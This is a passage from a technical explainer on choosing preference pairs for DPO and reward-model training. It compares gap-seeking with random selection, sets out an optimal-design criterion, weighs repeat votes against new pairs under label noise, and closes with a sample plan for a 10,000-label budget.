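Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may at least prevent such collapses. On harmlessness prompts with the weakest reward model, Gemma's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. But on general instructions with the same reward model, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.4 points with selected pairs and rose by 1.1 with random ones. Each setting had only three seeds, so a single collapsed run could produce either large drop.

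With active selection, each cycle of labelling and training also took 20 times as long, 181 seconds compared with 9. The extra time matters if a reward model supplies the labels almost for free. It matters less if people supply them, because three more minutes would cost about 19 cents at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, less than a single human label.

### What explains the difference

One likely reason is the range of candidates. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a selector can find pairs with a wide gap. Samples from one policy are much more alike. Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS with smaller pools:

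| Models in the pool | Policy gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

Gap-seeking gained almost nothing when all the models were strong. The five largest and five smallest models together did nearly as well as the full pool, with a third as many responses. The experiment shows that gap-seeking depends on varied candidates. It doesn't show that random selection would have done as well without them, because the team didn't test random pairs from the 15 largest models.

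How each team measured the gap probably matters too. DeltaUCB uses a separate scorer, and DPO starts only when the dataset is complete, so the policy hasn't yet learned to separate any of the pairs. The online selector uses the policy's own implicit rewards, which are all zero at the first step, so they can't guide the choice. Later it picks the pairs that the policy already separates most clearly, and DPO gives such a pair little weight if the label agrees with the policy.

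The entropy measure may introduce its own bias towards prompts with long answers, because Oh and colleagues sum it over all the tokens in a response.

Online training doesn't rule out a benefit from choosing comparisons carefully. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a Gemma policy continually as labels arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Better selection can account for only part of this tenfold reduction in labels, because the baseline was offline and their method also adds a small positive nudge to each reward. Their forecast of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

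A selector can also estimate how much a label would change the policy, instead of how far apart the responses are. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make this estimate from the policy's gradient. They request helpfulness and harmlessness labels for a pair separately, and report better results than earlier active methods at the same labelling cost.

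To settle this, researchers would have to compare the same selectors with random selection on both a varied pool and a single policy's samples. Until then, gap-seeking is a reasonable default for DPO with a varied pool, and random pairs are a reasonable default when the policy generates all the candidates.

### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

A scorer learns from labels, so it can't choose the first batch unless the developer already has a reward model. Han and colleagues propose a criterion that needs only the reference model and the candidates. They choose the set of pairs that would let DPO estimate its parameters most accurately, giving priority to the parameters that most affect the policy's output.

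Each response has a vector of features, such as the model's internal representation of its last token. In the simplest version, a comparison depends only on g, the difference between two such vectors multiplied by β. If two responses have nearly the same features, g is close to zero and the label provides almost no information. The average of ggᵀ over the selected pairs is the information matrix Σ, which measures how much information the labels provide about each direction in feature space.

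A second matrix, I, records how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in each direction. Han and colleagues prove that with n labels, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

trace(I · Σ⁻¹) / n

They prove an upper bound of this form for DPO and a matching lower bound for any method that learns from the same pairs. The best selection therefore minimises the trace.

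Suppose there are two independent directions, and an error in the first does four times as much damage as the same error in the second. If a share q of the pairs differ only in the first direction and the rest only in the second, the trace is

4/q + 1/(1 − q)

An even split gives a trace of 10. The minimum is 9, with two-thirds of the pairs in the first direction. Putting 95 per cent of the pairs there raises the trace to 24, and the developer would need 2.7 times as many labels as with the best split. Neglecting a direction increases the number of labels needed far more than getting the proportions slightly wrong, which helps to explain why random selection from varied candidates is hard to improve on.

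The ideal design depends on the parameters of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead. In simulations that matched their theory, this did almost as well as the ideal design and better than picking pairs uniformly. Choosing the responses that the reference model was most likely to write did badly.

They also tested the method on language models. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they chose 175 pairs in two ways. One test picked 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and the other picked one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each prompt. Both gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence than the baseline, averaged over 30 and 80 runs respectively. With Pythia-2.8B, they selected 50 or 60 per cent of 160,800 pairs from HH, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting policies' responses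 more often than the baseline's at all three sampling temperatures.

The baselines were weak because they used the first pairs in the file or the first two responses, and the language-model tests included no other active method. The HH test also used half of a large dataset, which is a generous budget, so it provides little evidence about what happens when labels are scarce.

The criterion also leaves out how predictable a label is. If one response is gibberish, its features may be very different from those of a good answer, so the pair looks informative even though the label is obvious. Removing broken responses before computing the design avoids the worst cases.

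### Repeat votes or new pairs

A developer can use the next label for a new pair or for one that has already been labelled. If every pair has one correct answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong 20 per cent of the time, taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate to 10.4 per cent.

We can compare the options by the squared correlation between the recorded and the correct label, (1 − 2ε)². It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for coin flips, and its inverse is the factor given earlier for how many more labels noise requires. Dividing it by the number of votes gives the information per label.

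| Votes per pair | Error rate | Squared correlation | Information per label | Pairs from 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 3,333 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 2,000 |

Ten thousand pairs with one vote each are worth 3,600 clean labels, while 3,333 pairs with three votes each are worth about 2,100. By this measure, it is better to buy new pairs even at an error rate of 40 per cent, where the information per vote is 0.040 with one vote per pair and 0.029 with three. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached the same conclusion for ordinary classification, provided that examples are cheap and the labellers are good enough.

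Much of the waste comes from votes that don't affect the result. If the first two labellers agree, the third can't change the majority, so asking for a third vote only when they differ gives the same labels with an average of 2.32 votes per pair instead of 3. In a test on image labels, *Minority Reports* (2025) cut costs by 35 per cent by pruning repeat votes and kept over 99.9 per cent of the majority labels.

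Repeats still pay in several situations:

- **New pairs are expensive.** If writing a prompt and producing its responses costs more than about 1.7 votes, three votes per pair give more information for the money than one. This can happen when experts have to write realistic medical or legal questions.

- **The model memorises wrong labels.** The calculation assumes that errors average out across similar pairs. *ActiveLab* (2023) compared buying only new labels with a method that could also relabel old examples. On a robot-navigation dataset with simulated labellers, relabelling appeared vital when more than 20 per cent of labels were wrong. The method chose which examples to relabel, so the result doesn't support repeating every label.

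- **A few labels look suspicious.** *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that checking the labels most likely to be wrong works better than double-checking at random. RLTHF, described in the previous section, applies the same idea to preference data.

- **Individual labels matter.** An example in a judge's prompt or a reference label in an audit has to be right by itself, because no larger dataset will average out its error.

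### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose a team wants to train a policy by DPO. It can pay for 10,000 human labels, expects about 20 per cent of them to be wrong, and can generate as many candidate responses as it likes.

| Stage | Labels | Pairs | Votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Judge audit | 1,200 | About 500 | 2, plus a third if they differ |
| Training | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1 |
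| Held-out test | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1 |

In the pilot, three people label each of 200 random pairs. If two labellers agree 68 per cent of the time on average, the error rate is about 20 per cent, with a plausible range of 16 to 24. The team reads the pairs they disagreed on and rewrites unclear instructions before spending more. This can save much of the budget, because the 7,000 training labels would be only as useful at a 30 per cent error rate as 3,100 labels at 20 per cent.

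The team audits an AI judge for accuracy and bias on about 500 new pairs. The repeat votes make the judge's accuracy easier to estimate because they leave less labeller error to correct for. If its mistakes are independent of the labellers', a judge that is right 85 per cent of the time would agree with 71 per cent of single votes but 78 per cent of majority votes. The team can use a judge that passes to compare trial policies during the project without using up human labels.

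To build training pairs, the team generates candidate responses with about ten models, including strong and weak ones and the policy itself. It removes broken responses and labels 1,000 random pairs, each from a different prompt, to train a scorer. It then labels another 1,000 pairs, 800 with the largest predicted gaps and 200 chosen at random.

The team then checks whether selection is worthwhile. It trains one policy on the 800 selected pairs and another on 800 random ones, and the AI judge compares them. If the selected pairs produce the better policy, the team labels the remaining 5,000 in the same proportions, updating the scorer after every 1,000. Otherwise it labels random pairs. The share of random pairs should be larger when training a reward model, since random selection did almost as well for reward models and covers more kinds of response.

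The team sets aside 1,200 prompts at the start for a final test and never trains on them. After training, one person per prompt compares the trained policy's response with the starting model's, shown in random order. The measured win rate has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. Labelling errors would reduce a true win rate of 55 per cent to a measured 53 per cent, which the test can only just distinguish from 50 per cent.

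If the team is training a reward model, it instead uses the 1,200 labels on random pairs from those prompts, because pairs with large predicted gaps are easier to rank and would overstate the reward model's accuracy.
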